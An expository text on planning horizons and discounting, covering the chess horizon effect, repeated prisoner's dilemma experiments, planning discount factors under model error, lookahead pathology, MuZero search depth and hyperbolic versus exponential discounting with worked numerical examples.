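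Suppose the opponent can trap a bishop by advancing a pawn. The program searches three half-moves and then checks whether either side can win a piece by capturing. If it retreats the bishop, the opponent advances the pawn, and the final check shows that the bishop is lost. If the program first offers a pawn that the opponent ought to take, its retreat becomes the third half-move and the opponent's pawn advance becomes the fourth, which the program never simulates. It concludes that it can save the bishop by giving up a pawn.

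One move later, the threat to the bishop is within the program's search depth again, so the program looks for something else to give up. Some programs of the period repeated this for five or six moves and turned a clear lead into a hopeless position.

An agent that discounts may also give up reward to postpone a loss, but no more than the delay is worth to it. If it is about to lose 9 units of reward and can postpone the loss by three steps, the delay is worth 9(1 − 0.99³), or about 0.27, at γ = 0.99. An undiscounted agent with a three-step window would give up anything up to 9, because the postponed loss falls outside its window.

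The same defect can make a program take a smaller gain too early. If a pawn can safely become a queen in several moves, but the program searches only three half-moves ahead, it may rush the pawn forward and let the opponent trade a knight for it, because the search ends before the slower plan produces a queen.

Searching deeper moves the horizon but does not remove it, so programmers let the depth vary. The Chessprogramming wiki lists two common ways to do this. Quiescence search continues until the position has settled down, and extensions add depth after forcing moves such as checks. Both reduce the errors, but a slow threat that involves no checks or captures can still lie beyond the point where the program stops.

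### When both players know which round is the last

The end of a chess program's search is artificial, since the game continues past it. A real last round can also change behaviour long before it arrives, most strongly for players who foresee it clearly.

If both players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the previous section know that there will be exactly ten rounds, both defect in round ten, because nobody can punish a defection afterwards. Both can foresee this in round nine, and nothing they do then will change round ten, so they defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

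*Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss, 2002) gives the standard result that defection in every round is the only equilibrium outcome of a prisoner's dilemma repeated any finite number of times. It then studies an exception, in which cooperating gradually makes defection less attractive to the players. If defection becomes unattractive enough, the players will cooperate even late in the game, so reasoning backward from the last round no longer rules out cooperation in earlier ones.

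In an ordinary repeated game without such changes, theory predicts the same behavior over a million rounds as over two if players know which round is last. A game with no known last round can support cooperation even if it is likely to be short. Earlier experiments had found more cooperation in some games that were likely to continue, but players could have been responding to the number of rounds they expected rather than to the lack of a known end. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) tested whether not knowing the last round affects real players.

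Dal Bó had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play games for money. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on. The chance of another round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so the expected length was one, two or four rounds. In the other sessions, the games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, and everyone knew it. Nobody met the same opponent in more than one game. The table shows how many players cooperated in each round, leaving out the first three games of each type, when the players were still learning.

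| Type of game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, random-ending sessions | 9.2% | | | |
| One round, fixed-length sessions | 10.3% | | | |
| Random ending, two rounds expected | 30.9% | 26.1% | 19.9% | 12.5% |
| Exactly two rounds | 13.3% | 6.9% | | |
| Random ending, four rounds expected | 46.2% | 40.8% | 38.8% | 34.6% |
| Exactly four rounds | 34.6% | 21.6% | 19.0% | 10.6% |

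The fairest comparison is in round one, when players in the paired games expect the same number of remaining rounds. In that round, the cooperation rate was higher when the ending was random, by about 18 percentage points in the shorter games and 12 in the longer ones. By the last round of the fixed four-round games, cooperation had fallen to about the level in single-round games.

Dal Bó ran a more demanding test using two games with different payoffs. Each player earned 65 points for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection in the first game, and 75 and 45 in the second. In both games, a lone defector earned 100 and the other player earned 10. With grim trigger, where a single defection ends cooperation for good, players can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 0.538 in the first game and 0.455 in the second. At a chance of 1/2, cooperation is therefore an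 equilibrium only in the second game. At that chance, both players cooperated in 18.8% of rounds in the second game and 3.2% in the first.

Backward induction describes the fixed-length games less well. It predicts no cooperation, yet more than a third of players cooperated in the first of four rounds. As players gained experience, cooperation across all four rounds fell from 32% in the first game to 21% in the tenth. We can't tell from these figures whether the cooperators failed to think through to the last round or expected their opponents not to.

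In Dal Bó and Fréchette's later study, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, each person played between 23 and 77 games with random endings. Cooperation declined to low levels with experience when the payoffs and the chance of continuing could not support it in equilibrium. Not knowing which round would be the last was therefore not enough to keep people cooperating.

### Players who cannot see the end

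Backward induction requires players to reason from the last round back to the first. The economist Philippe Jehiel asked what happens if each player can predict only a limited number of moves.

*Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games* (Jehiel, 1995) introduced a model in which two players take turns forever. Before each move, a player predicts the next n moves for each available action and picks the action with the highest average payoff over that stretch. The two players may have different values of n. In equilibrium, their predictions must be correct, including predictions about what would follow actions that neither player takes. At least one such equilibrium always exists, and the players' predictions in it repeat in a cycle.

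*Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998) offers a possible explanation for how short-sighted players come to predict so well. Each player starts with a set of possible forecasting rules, acts on the most plausible one, and treats a rule as less plausible when it fails to match what happens. Players also make occasional mistakes, which let them discover what follows moves they would not normally make. As the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero, the players almost certainly end up in one of the model's equilibria.

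In *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*, Jehiel (2001) argues that limited foresight can sometimes lead players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma to cooperate throughout, while defection throughout cannot occur. This result seems to depend on the added assumption that a player's assessment of future payoffs also depends on a state of mind that varies at random. In the 1998 version, which lacks this assumption, permanent defection is always one of the equilibria, because a player who correctly expects the other to defect whatever happens does best to defect too, however many moves they foresee.

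*Three steps ahead* treats foresight as something players might choose. The players do not know at first how long their prisoner's dilemma will last, and those with more foresight learn earlier when it will end. Each has some chance of noticing how much foresight the other has. If that chance is neither too small nor too large, a mix of players who look one step ahead and players who look three can be stable, and they cooperate in the early rounds. More foresight has a disadvantage in such a population, because a partner who notices it can expect an earlier defection.

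Whether short sight is good for a group depends on the game. Mirrokni and colleagues compared players who consider only the immediate effect of a move with players who look two or more moves ahead. They worked with mathematical models of several kinds of competition:

- In auctions for advertising space, short-sighted bidders can reach outcomes that waste almost all of the possible value. Bidders who look two moves ahead always secure at least a fixed fraction of it.
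- When two firms choose how much to produce, looking two moves ahead raises output by 12.5% and the total benefit to society by 5.5%. Looking further ahead than that brings society no additional benefit.
- In one class of games about sharing resources, short-sighted players always do reasonably well, and looking two moves ahead can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

One difficulty is that a player with a limited horizon misjudges the other players. A player who looks two moves ahead simulates their own move and then the opponent's reply, so the simulated opponent looks only one move ahead. The real opponent also looks two moves ahead and may choose a different move. Jehiel avoids this problem by requiring predictions to be correct. *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) instead models players who are unsure how far their opponents can see.

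### When a fixed horizon does no harm

A cut-off does no harm if nothing beyond it could change which first action is best. This is true when the task ends by the cut-off. It is also true when every option leads to the same state by then, because whatever follows adds the same amount to each option.

With discounting, an agent that ignores everything beyond a long enough window chooses the same first action as one that counts all future rewards, provided rewards have an upper limit and there is no tie for the best first action. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ. All rewards after the first d steps are then worth at most γᵈ/(1 − γ) now. If the best first action beats the next best by more than this, ignoring those rewards cannot change the choice. For a lead of 0.1, a window of 44 steps is long enough at γ = 0.9, and 688 steps at γ = 0.99. Results that guarantee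 the best first action stays the same for all windows beyond some length are known as planning-horizon theorems.

Economists have related results, called turnpike theorems, about the whole plan. Under suitable conditions, the best plan for a long but finite period stays close to one course for most of the period and leaves it only near the end. That course does not depend on the end date, much as the best route for a long drive uses the same motorway for a range of destinations. This is reassuring for an agent with a receding horizon, because it carries out only the first step of each plan and never reaches the part that the end of the window distorts.

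The reassurance holds only for the weights the agent uses inside its window. In the idling example without discounting, the best first action also stops changing, because idling is best for every window of three steps or more. The agent therefore keeps idling and never works. If its rewards should be discounted at γ = 0.99, a longer window would not help.

Without discounting, the best first action may also keep changing as the window grows. Suppose one option gives rewards of 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on forever, and another gives 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. The second option is ahead by 1 over any odd number of steps, and the first is ahead by 1 over any even number. With discounting, the second is better over an endless future at every γ below 1, but the agent may need a long window to choose it consistently. At γ = 0.9, the choice stops alternating once the window reaches 29 steps. At γ = 0.99,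 it takes 527 steps, more than five times the effective horizon.

Jehiel's 1995 paper contains a corresponding result for games. Jehiel calls an equilibrium hyperstable if it remains an equilibrium for all sufficiently large values of both players' foresight, and shows that such equilibria exist. Players in one who already see far enough ahead would have no reason to change their moves if they could see further.

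## Does looking further ahead always lead to better choices?

An agent with an exact model of its task and unlimited computing power never does worse by looking as far ahead as the task requires. If a designer judges its choices at a discount factor of 0.99, planning at 0.99 finds the policy with the highest return by that standard. Looking further ahead, but not far enough, can still lead to a worse choice. In the hazard fork, where a gain of 50 is followed by an equal loss, an agent that plans at γ = 0.2 takes the safe 10, which has the higher undiscounted total. Raising its discount factor to 0.5 makes it take the 50 instead.

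Most agents have to estimate a model of their environment from limited experience. Each extra step of a plan accounts for more of an action's consequences, but it also relies on those estimates again. An agent with a poor model may therefore do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one its designer cares about.

### Planning at one discount factor and scoring at another

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two discount factors that people usually treat as one. The evaluation discount factor is part of the task and determines how good a policy is. The planning discount factor is what the agent uses to compute its policy, and the designer can set it lower. The planning loss is how much less return the agent's policy earns than the best policy, using the evaluation discount factor for both, in the state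 where that gap is largest.

Suppose the evaluation discount factor is 0.99, and an agent must choose between a reward of 15 now and a gamble. If the gamble succeeds, it pays 1 at every later step forever, which is worth 99. The true chance of success is 10%, so the gamble is worth 9.9 and the agent should take the 15. But the agent has seen only five trials of the gamble, and it treats the share of successes as the true probability. One success in five makes the gamble look worth 19.8. The agent sees at least one success 41% of the time, and then it wrongly chooses the gamble. An agent that plans at γ = 0.9 values even a certain success at 9, so it always takes the 15.

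If the true chance were 50%, the gamble would be worth 49.5 and the agent planning at 0.9 would always choose wrongly. The agent planning at 0.99 would choose wrongly only if all five trials failed, which happens about 3% of the time. A lower planning discount factor makes the agent give less weight to distant rewards whether or not it has good evidence for them, so it helps only where overestimating distant rewards does more harm than missing real ones.

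The problem arises when the agent treats the success rate it estimated from five trials as the true rate, which engineers call certainty equivalence. An agent could instead consider every possible success rate and weight each by how plausible it is. If its starting beliefs were sound, it would then have no reason to shorten its horizon, but this kind of planning usually takes too much computation to do in full.

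### A limit on the planning loss

Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the planning loss for an agent that knows the rewards but estimates the transition probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

R_max · (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + 2R_max / (1 − γ)² · √( log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n )

γ_eval is the evaluation discount factor and γ is the planning discount factor. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state. |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal.

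The part before the plus sign is an upper bound on the return lost by planning with a short horizon when the model is perfect. It equals R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons. With γ_eval = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, this is 100 − 10 = 90. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 adds between 0 and 90 to the return of any policy, so a policy that is best at 0.9 can fall short of the best policy at 0.99 by at most 90.

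Losses in some tasks come close to the limit of 90, even though no return can exceed 100. Suppose one option gives 1 at each of the next seven steps and then nothing, while another gives nothing for seven steps and then 1 forever. At γ = 0.9 they are worth 5.22 and 4.78, so the agent takes the early rewards. At γ = 0.99 they are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so that choice loses about 86.

The part after the plus sign is the loss from using an imperfect model. It halves each time n quadruples, and it grows with γ, partly because the number of candidate policies, |Π|, grows too. Jiang and colleagues hold the rewards fixed and count every policy that would be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one (barring ties), which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, so errors about what happens next can't mislead the agent. As γ rises, the set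 gains policies and loses none, because a policy that is optimal at γ = 0.9 is also optimal at γ = 0.99 if each action is given a 91% chance of leaving the state unchanged and otherwise works as before. When γ is close enough to 1, the set includes at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, or 256 out of 1,024 in a task with ten states and two actions.

With more candidates, it is more likely that one looks good only because of accidents in the data. Statisticians call this overfitting, and they often prevent it by allowing fewer candidates. Lowering the planning discount factor has the same effect.

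The policy count is the new idea in the formula, but it has little effect on the size of the limit. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) estimated the count for random tasks with ten states and two actions, and found that it grows gradually with γ, to about 17 at γ = 0.9. This must be an undercount at high γ, because the paper sampled transition probabilities at random and would have missed policies that are optimal only in contrived worlds. Replacing 17 with all 1,024 possible policies raises the limit on the loss from an imperfect model by only 17% at 99% certainty, because the count is inside a logarithm and a square root. By comparison, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor 1/(1 − γ)² by 100.

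The limit is very loose for ordinary amounts of data. In the same ten-state task, no loss can exceed 100, but the limit is about 195 at γ = 0.9 with 20 observations of each action in each state. It drops below 100 only when n, the number of observations per action in each state, exceeds 2,200. The γ with the smallest limit is 0 until n passes roughly 100, and it reaches 0.99 only when n is around 900,000. Arumugam and colleagues also give 900,000 for the upper threshold, but they give 50,000 for the lower one, which does not follow from the formula and their policy count.

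### What happens with real data sets

Jiang and colleagues tested whether looking further ahead leads to better choices, using 1,000 randomly generated tasks with ten states, two actions and an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. Each data set contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions, an average of 2.5 to 25 observations per state-action pair. As the planning discount factor rose, the planning loss first fell and then rose. The discount factor with the lowest loss moved closer to 0.99 as the agent got more data. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same pattern.

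The best γ therefore rises with the amount of data, as the formula predicts, but the formula is a poor guide to what the best γ is. The limit is smallest at γ = 0 for every data set in these experiments, yet the agents did better with γ above 0.

In a related test, Jiang and colleagues scored each policy twice, once in the agent's estimated model and once in the real task. As γ rose, the score in the estimated model kept improving, but the score in the real task improved and then got worse. A designer who saw only the agent's predictions would always choose the longest horizon.

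Shortening the horizon is only one way to prevent this. Arumugam and colleagues also had agents plan as if a fixed share of their actions would be random. Such an agent gives a lower value to plans that work only if every step goes exactly as predicted. A moderate share of random actions worked best, and the best share fell as data accumulated. The results for the discount factor were similar, except that the best value rose with more data.

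An agent can also improve its model by drawing on earlier tasks. In Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), *POMRL*, the agent faces a series of related tasks and estimates each one's transition probabilities by mixing the average from past tasks with new observations. The past average gets a weight of

α = 1 / (σ²(1 + 1/t)m + 1),

where t is the number of the current task, m is the number of new observations per action and state, and σ measures how much the tasks differ. After many tasks with σ = 0.1, the past average gets a weight of about 95% if there are five new observations and 17% if there are 500. The agent's model gets better with each task, so it can gradually raise its planning discount factor even if it never gets more data per task.

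The right horizon also depends on how much the agent's actions affect the next state. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016) look for features of a task that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. Suppose that changing the action changes the next state at most 10% of the time, and that no two states differ in value by more than 1 at γ = 0.9. Their upper bound on the loss from planning at γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99 is then about 8.3, compared with 90 in the general case. If actions have no effect on the next state, the loss is zero even for an agent that considers only immediate reward.

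Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, extend this approach to models that the agent estimates from data. In their example of a recommendation system, the designer can treat each recommendation as a separate choice if today's has no effect on how well tomorrow's will work. They also conclude that a shorter horizon may be especially useful when the agent can't observe the full state, as is common in practice. Their limit depends on the true model, which the designer doesn't have, so it is more useful for judging which tasks suit a short horizon than for calculating γ.

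A long horizon can cause problems even for an agent that learns by trial and error without planning through a model. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, trained a simulated one-legged robot at discount factors from 0.9 to 1 and scored it on its undiscounted total reward. It did best at about 0.99. At lower values it gave too little weight to later rewards, and at higher values learning became unstable. They cite Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) for the view that a lower discount factor acts as a regulariser, meaning that it reduces noise in learning but adds some bias.

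Tessler and Mannor propose keeping the discount factor low and changing the rewards. They prove that, for tasks of fixed length and any γ above 0, some set of substitute rewards makes an agent rank courses of action by the undiscounted total of the original rewards. The substitute rewards may have to depend on the time step, and the agent has to learn them from experience.

### Why deeper search can make a game program worse

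Around 1980, the computer scientists Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied lookahead pathology, in which a program chooses worse moves when it searches deeper, even though it knows the rules of the game perfectly. This is caused by errors in the program's estimates of how good the positions at the end of its search are.

In a game with two moves at every position and no draws, a position is lost for the player to move only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent can win. If the final results are independent and the share of positions won for the player to move, p, is the same at every level, then p = 1 − p², so p is about 62%.

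Suppose the program gives the wrong score to a random 10% of the positions where it stops searching. When it searches one move ahead, it scores a lost position correctly only if it scores both positions that can follow correctly. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so its error rate for lost positions rises from 10% to 19%. For a won position with one winning move, it makes an error only if it scores the winning move as a loss and the losing move correctly, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. If both moves win, it has to score both as losses, which happens 1% of the time.

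About three quarters of won positions in this game have only one winning move, so the drop in errors there does not make up for the increase in lost positions. Repeating the calculation gives the following overall error rates.

| Moves searched | Share of positions misjudged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 10 | 39% |

A deeper search combines more unreliable scores, and a single error can change the evaluation of a whole branch. The errors would grow unless the program's scores became about a fifth more accurate with each extra move.

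Chess programs generally play better when they search deeper, so real games must break some of these assumptions, most importantly independence. A strong position in chess usually offers several good moves, and positions a move apart tend to have similar values. If every won position in the example had two winning moves, searching two moves ahead would reduce the error rate from 10% to 3.6% for won positions and 2% for lost ones. The scores also tend to become more accurate as the game approaches its end, and some lines of play end in checkmate within the search, where the result is certain.

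### Search depth in agents that learn their own model

Many newer agents have both problems because they learn the model they search with and the values they assign where the search stops. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested how much search helps MuZero, a DeepMind agent of this kind. Their eight tasks included Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, small-board Go and control of simulated bodies.

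Limiting the search to two steps during training made little difference in most tasks, and performance remained reasonable even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper search helped in those two and in two other tasks, but it hurt performance in Minipacman, a simplified maze game. Search helped mostly during training, by giving the agent better examples to learn from. Agents that searched only during training reached a median of 90% of the full program's score, compared with 47% for agents that never looked more than one step ahead.

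Once the agents were trained, adding a lot more search made them slightly worse. Hamrick and colleagues let them run up to 625 simulations per move, each following one imagined line of play. Across seven of the tasks, the median score with 625 simulations was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual 10 to 50.

Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with an exact simulator to test whether the model's errors caused the decline. In unfamiliar mazes, scores started to fall at about 125 simulations with the learned model and at 3,125 with the simulator. The exact simulator delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, because the agent still relied on imperfect value estimates. Even with the simulator, a breadth-first search, which tries every move equally, did far worse than no search. Hamrick and colleagues think this is because breadth-first search reaches positions the agent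 would rarely choose to enter, where the agent's value estimates are least reliable.

A model that predicts the next step well may still be a poor basis for a long plan. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested this in a reproduction of LeWorldModel, a system that learns to predict how a scene will change after an action. The task was to steer a dot to a goal in an arena with two rooms and one door. The near goals were 25 frames ahead in a recorded run, and the far goals were 100. Singh compared three trained versions on 50 attempts each. A one-step error of 1 means the model predicts no better than assuming nothing moves.

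| Version | One-step error | Near goals reached in 50 steps | Far goals reached in 50 steps | Far goals reached in 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original developers' version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The more accurate versions did better on near goals, although with 50 attempts the differences could be chance. On far goals, the least accurate version was clearly the best. The most accurate version came second, so planning did not get steadily worse as prediction improved. Both more accurate versions tended to overshoot, and after 50 steps they were on average further from the far goals than an agent moving at random.

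Singh suggests that an accurate model may lead the planner to commit to extreme actions, but did not test this. The least accurate version also predicts from one frame, while the others use three. With only three versions and one training run each, we can't tell which difference matters. The experiment also varied the distance to the goal but kept the planning depth at 25 steps. The planner scored each plan only by how close its last predicted state was to the goal. That score is a leaf estimate, so the failures on far goals may come more from the estimate than from the predictions leading up to it.

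A model can also be reliable in one part of a task and unreliable in another, and then no single planning depth suits the whole task. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how quickly its prediction errors build up around each state and adjusts its planning horizon to match. This agent learned good policies more efficiently than the agents it was compared with.

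### How far ahead a task requires an agent to look

Some tasks can last hundreds of steps and still need very little foresight. One measure of the foresight a task needs is its effective planning window, the number of steps of reward an agent must consider to pick an optimal action. Suppose an agent has 20 steps, and at each one it can move forward along a ten-step corridor or stay where it is. Once it reaches the end, it earns 1 per step. A search that ignores everything after its last step must look about ten steps ahead before moving scores higher than staying.

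The agent can plan fewer steps ahead if it can estimate what comes later. It could try each action many times, acting at random for the rest of the task each time, and compare the average rewards. The random runs earn more on average after a step forward because they start closer to the end, so looking one step ahead is enough.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, base a different measure on this method. Their algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random runs to the end of the task, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. With A actions to choose from, each decision takes Aᵏ × m runs. They combine depth and number of runs into one figure,

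H = k + log_A m,

using the k that makes H smallest among those that find an optimal policy with enough runs. With four actions, one step of lookahead and 16 runs per action, the agent needs 64 runs. This is the number of possible sequences of three actions, so H = 3.

Laidlaw and colleagues call H the "effective horizon", but it is unrelated to the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) used so far. H measures how hard it is to find good actions in a task, while 1/(1 − γ) measures how much an agent cares about later rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues set γ = 1 throughout their paper, which makes 1/(1 − γ) infinite but leaves H finite.

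In most of 155 tasks without randomness (67 Atari games, 55 levels from a set of procedurally generated games and 33 grid worlds), H was much smaller than the length of the task, which ranged from 10 to 200 steps. In 104 of the tasks, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that gave the best average result when followed by random play. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 tasks (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

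## Will an agent keep to its plan as the sooner reward comes near?

An agent that discounts by the same factor at every step keeps to its plan unless it learns something new. Under most other kinds of discounting, an agent may plan to wait for a larger reward but then take a smaller, sooner one when it gets close. The best-known example is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward D days away a weight of 1/(1 + kD), where k sets how quickly the weight falls.

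Suppose k is 0.2 and the agent can have either 50 on a certain day or 100 ten days after that.

| Days until the 50 | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.1 | 11.1 | 100 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 14.3 | 100 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 100 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | neither |
| 2 | 35.7 | 29.4 | 50 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50 |

Twenty days before the 50 is due, the agent intends to wait for the 100. At five days it is indifferent, and after that it prefers the 50. The rewards, their dates and k stay the same throughout.

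The agent changes its mind because its discount rate rises as the delay shrinks. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) gives the rate at delay D as k/(1 + kD), which here is 20% a day for an immediate reward, 10% at five days and 4% at 20 days. When the sooner reward is 20 days away, waiting ten more days reduces a reward's weight from 1/5 to 1/7, a drop of 29%. The same wait reduces the weight from 1 to 1/3, a drop of 67%, once the sooner reward is available.

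With a constant discount factor γ, ten more days of delay always multiply a reward's weight by γ¹⁰. On every date, an agent with γ = 0.95 values a reward of 100 at 1.2 times a reward of 50 that comes ten days sooner, so it always waits. At γ = 0.9 the ratio is only 0.7, so the agent always takes the 50.

A hyperbolic agent prefers the larger of two rewards if both are far enough away, however long the gap between them. Its preference later reverses only if it would take the smaller reward when it is immediate. In this example, the agent would wait even when the smaller reward was immediate if the later reward were more than 150.

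### Why only a constant rate prevents reversals

According to Lattimore and Hutter, the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that when a reward's weight depends only on its delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals.

Let w(D) be the weight an agent gives to a reward D steps away. Suppose the agent can have reward A on one date or reward B one step later.

1. When A is D + 1 steps away, the agent prefers A if A/B is greater than w(D + 2)/w(D + 1).
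2. One step later, it prefers A if A/B is greater than w(D + 1)/w(D).
3. If those two ratios of weights differ, some pair of rewards has an A/B between them, and the agent changes its mind about that pair.
4. To prevent every reversal, the ratio must therefore be the same at every delay. Call it γ. Then w(1) = γw(0), w(2) = γ²w(0) and so on, which is exponential discounting.

Suppose an agent with a hyperbolic discount rate of k = 0.2 must choose between a reward of 90 and a reward of 100 a day later. When the 90 is 20 days away, the agent values the options at 18 and 19.2, so it plans to wait for the 100. On the day the 90 is available, it values them at 90 and 83.3 and takes the 90. Its preference reverses because the extra day multiplies a reward's value by 0.962 when the sooner reward is 20 days away, but by 0.833 when that reward is immediate. The ratio of the two rewards, A/B, is 0.9,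 which lies between these factors.

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) says that almost all types of discounting other than exponential lead to time-inconsistent preferences. This is right if the weights depend only on the delay, but many more types are time-consistent if the weights can also depend on the date.

### Weights that change with the agent's age

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) study agents whose weights can depend on their age in *Time Consistent Discounting*. At each age, the agent has a list of weights, one for each future date. They prove that the agent is time-consistent exactly when each later list is a multiple of the first over the remaining dates. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which option is best. If a later list is not a multiple of the first, the relative weight of at least two dates has changed, and the agent will change its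 mind about some pair of rewards.

A designer can therefore make an agent time-consistent by giving each calendar date a weight that never changes. The weights can follow any curve. For example, an agent might count every reward up to step 10 in full and ignore everything later. At both step 0 and step 8, it ignores a reward due at step 12.

If an agent's planning window moves with it, its preferences are not time-consistent. Suppose an agent always counts the current step and the next nine, and can have either a reward of 50 at step 8 or 100 at step 12. At step 0 its window ends at step 9, so it plans to take the 50. At step 3 the window reaches step 12, and the agent switches to the 100. This switch favours the later reward, but a moving window can also make an agent postpone a task forever, as in the earlier idling example.

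An agent can have weights that look hyperbolic at every age and still keep to its plans. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes power discounting, which gives a reward at date t a weight of 1/tᵖ, with p greater than 1. With p = 2, an agent gives a reward ten steps away 25% of the weight of an immediate one at step 10, and 83% at step 100. The agent becomes more patient with age and its effective horizon grows, but the relative weight of any two dates never changes. Resetting its clock to an earlier date would change those relative weights and could make it abandon its plans.

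### Present bias

Economists often use a simpler model called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, or β–δ discounting. It gives an immediate reward a weight of 1 and later rewards weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. δ is the ordinary discount factor, written γ elsewhere, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of every later reward. The model is the same as exponential discounting when β is 1, and a lower β gives the agent a present bias. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed the model in 1968, and David Laibson used it in his 1997 article *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*.

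Suppose β = 1/2 and δ = 1, and an agent can have 60 on a certain day or 100 ten days later. The day before the 60 is available, the agent values the rewards at 30 and 50, so it plans to wait. On the day, it values them at 60 and 50, so it takes the 60. When δ is 1, as in the other examples here, the agent changes its mind only when the smaller reward becomes immediate. A hyperbolic agent can change its mind days earlier.

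Present bias leads an agent to delay costs. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, an agent with β = 0.8 prefers the seven hours. On 1 April, it counts those seven hours in full but the later eight as only 6.4, so it puts the work off.

### Does it help to foresee one's own bias?

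O'Donoghue and Rabin call an agent naive if its preferences will change but it expects them to stay the same, and sophisticated if it correctly predicts what it will do later. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) adds a pre-committed agent, which chooses a plan at the start and can force itself to follow it. A sophisticated agent without this ability has to look for a plan that it will still want to follow at each later step.

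O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate the difference with a person who can see a film on only one of the next four Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order. Suppose β = 1/2.

A time-consistent person waits for the best film in week 4. The naive person plans to do the same. In week 1 they compare that week's film, worth 3, with half the best film's value of 13, or 6.5, and wait. In week 2 the film is worth 5, so they wait again. But in week 3 the film is worth 8, which is more than 6.5, so they go.

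The sophisticated person works backwards. They know they would give in during week 3, so in week 2 they would compare 5 with half of 8, or 4, and go. In week 1 they therefore compare 3 with half of 5, or 2.5, so they go at once and see the worst film.

The result is bad even by the person's own standard in week 1. Judged from that week, the film that the naive person sees in week 3 is worth 4, while going immediately is worth 3. The sophisticated person would like to wait for the week 3 film but knows that they would go in week 2 instead. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this "unwinding" to the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players who foresee defection in the last round defect from the start.

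Foresight has the opposite effect when the cost comes first. In another version of the example, quoted in *Getting Rational Now or Later*, the person must write a report within four weeks and miss one of the films to do it. The report's benefit is the same whenever they write it. A time-consistent person writes it in week 1 and misses the worst film. The naive person always expects to write it the following week and ends up missing the best film in week 4.

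The sophisticated person knows that in week 3 they would put the report off until week 4. In week 2, they would therefore be choosing between missing a film worth 5 now and missing one worth 13 in week 4, which counts as 6.5, so they would write the report in week 2. In week 1, missing that week's film counts as 3 and missing the week 2 film counts as half of 5, or 2.5, so they decide to wait until week 2.

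| Person | Sees one film | Misses one film to write a report |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent (β = 1) | week 4, gains 13 | week 1, loses 3 |
| Naive (β = 1/2) | week 3, gains 8 | week 4, loses 13 |
| Sophisticated (β = 1/2) | week 1, gains 3 | week 2, loses 5 |

In both versions, the sophisticated person acts earlier than the naive one. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that in tasks of this kind, a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive person with the same preferences, because waiting is less attractive to someone who expects to choose badly later. Acting earlier helps when the bias makes people act too late, as with the report, and hurts when it already makes them act too early, as with the film.

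Whether one outcome is better than another depends on which of the person's changing preferences count. O'Donoghue and Rabin think the natural standard in most situations is the long-run view, or what a fully informed person would want in advance for their own future behaviour. By that standard, the best film is worth 13 and the worst is worth 3. But they say few of their comparisons depend on this standard, because in most of them one outcome is, roughly speaking, better from every point in time.

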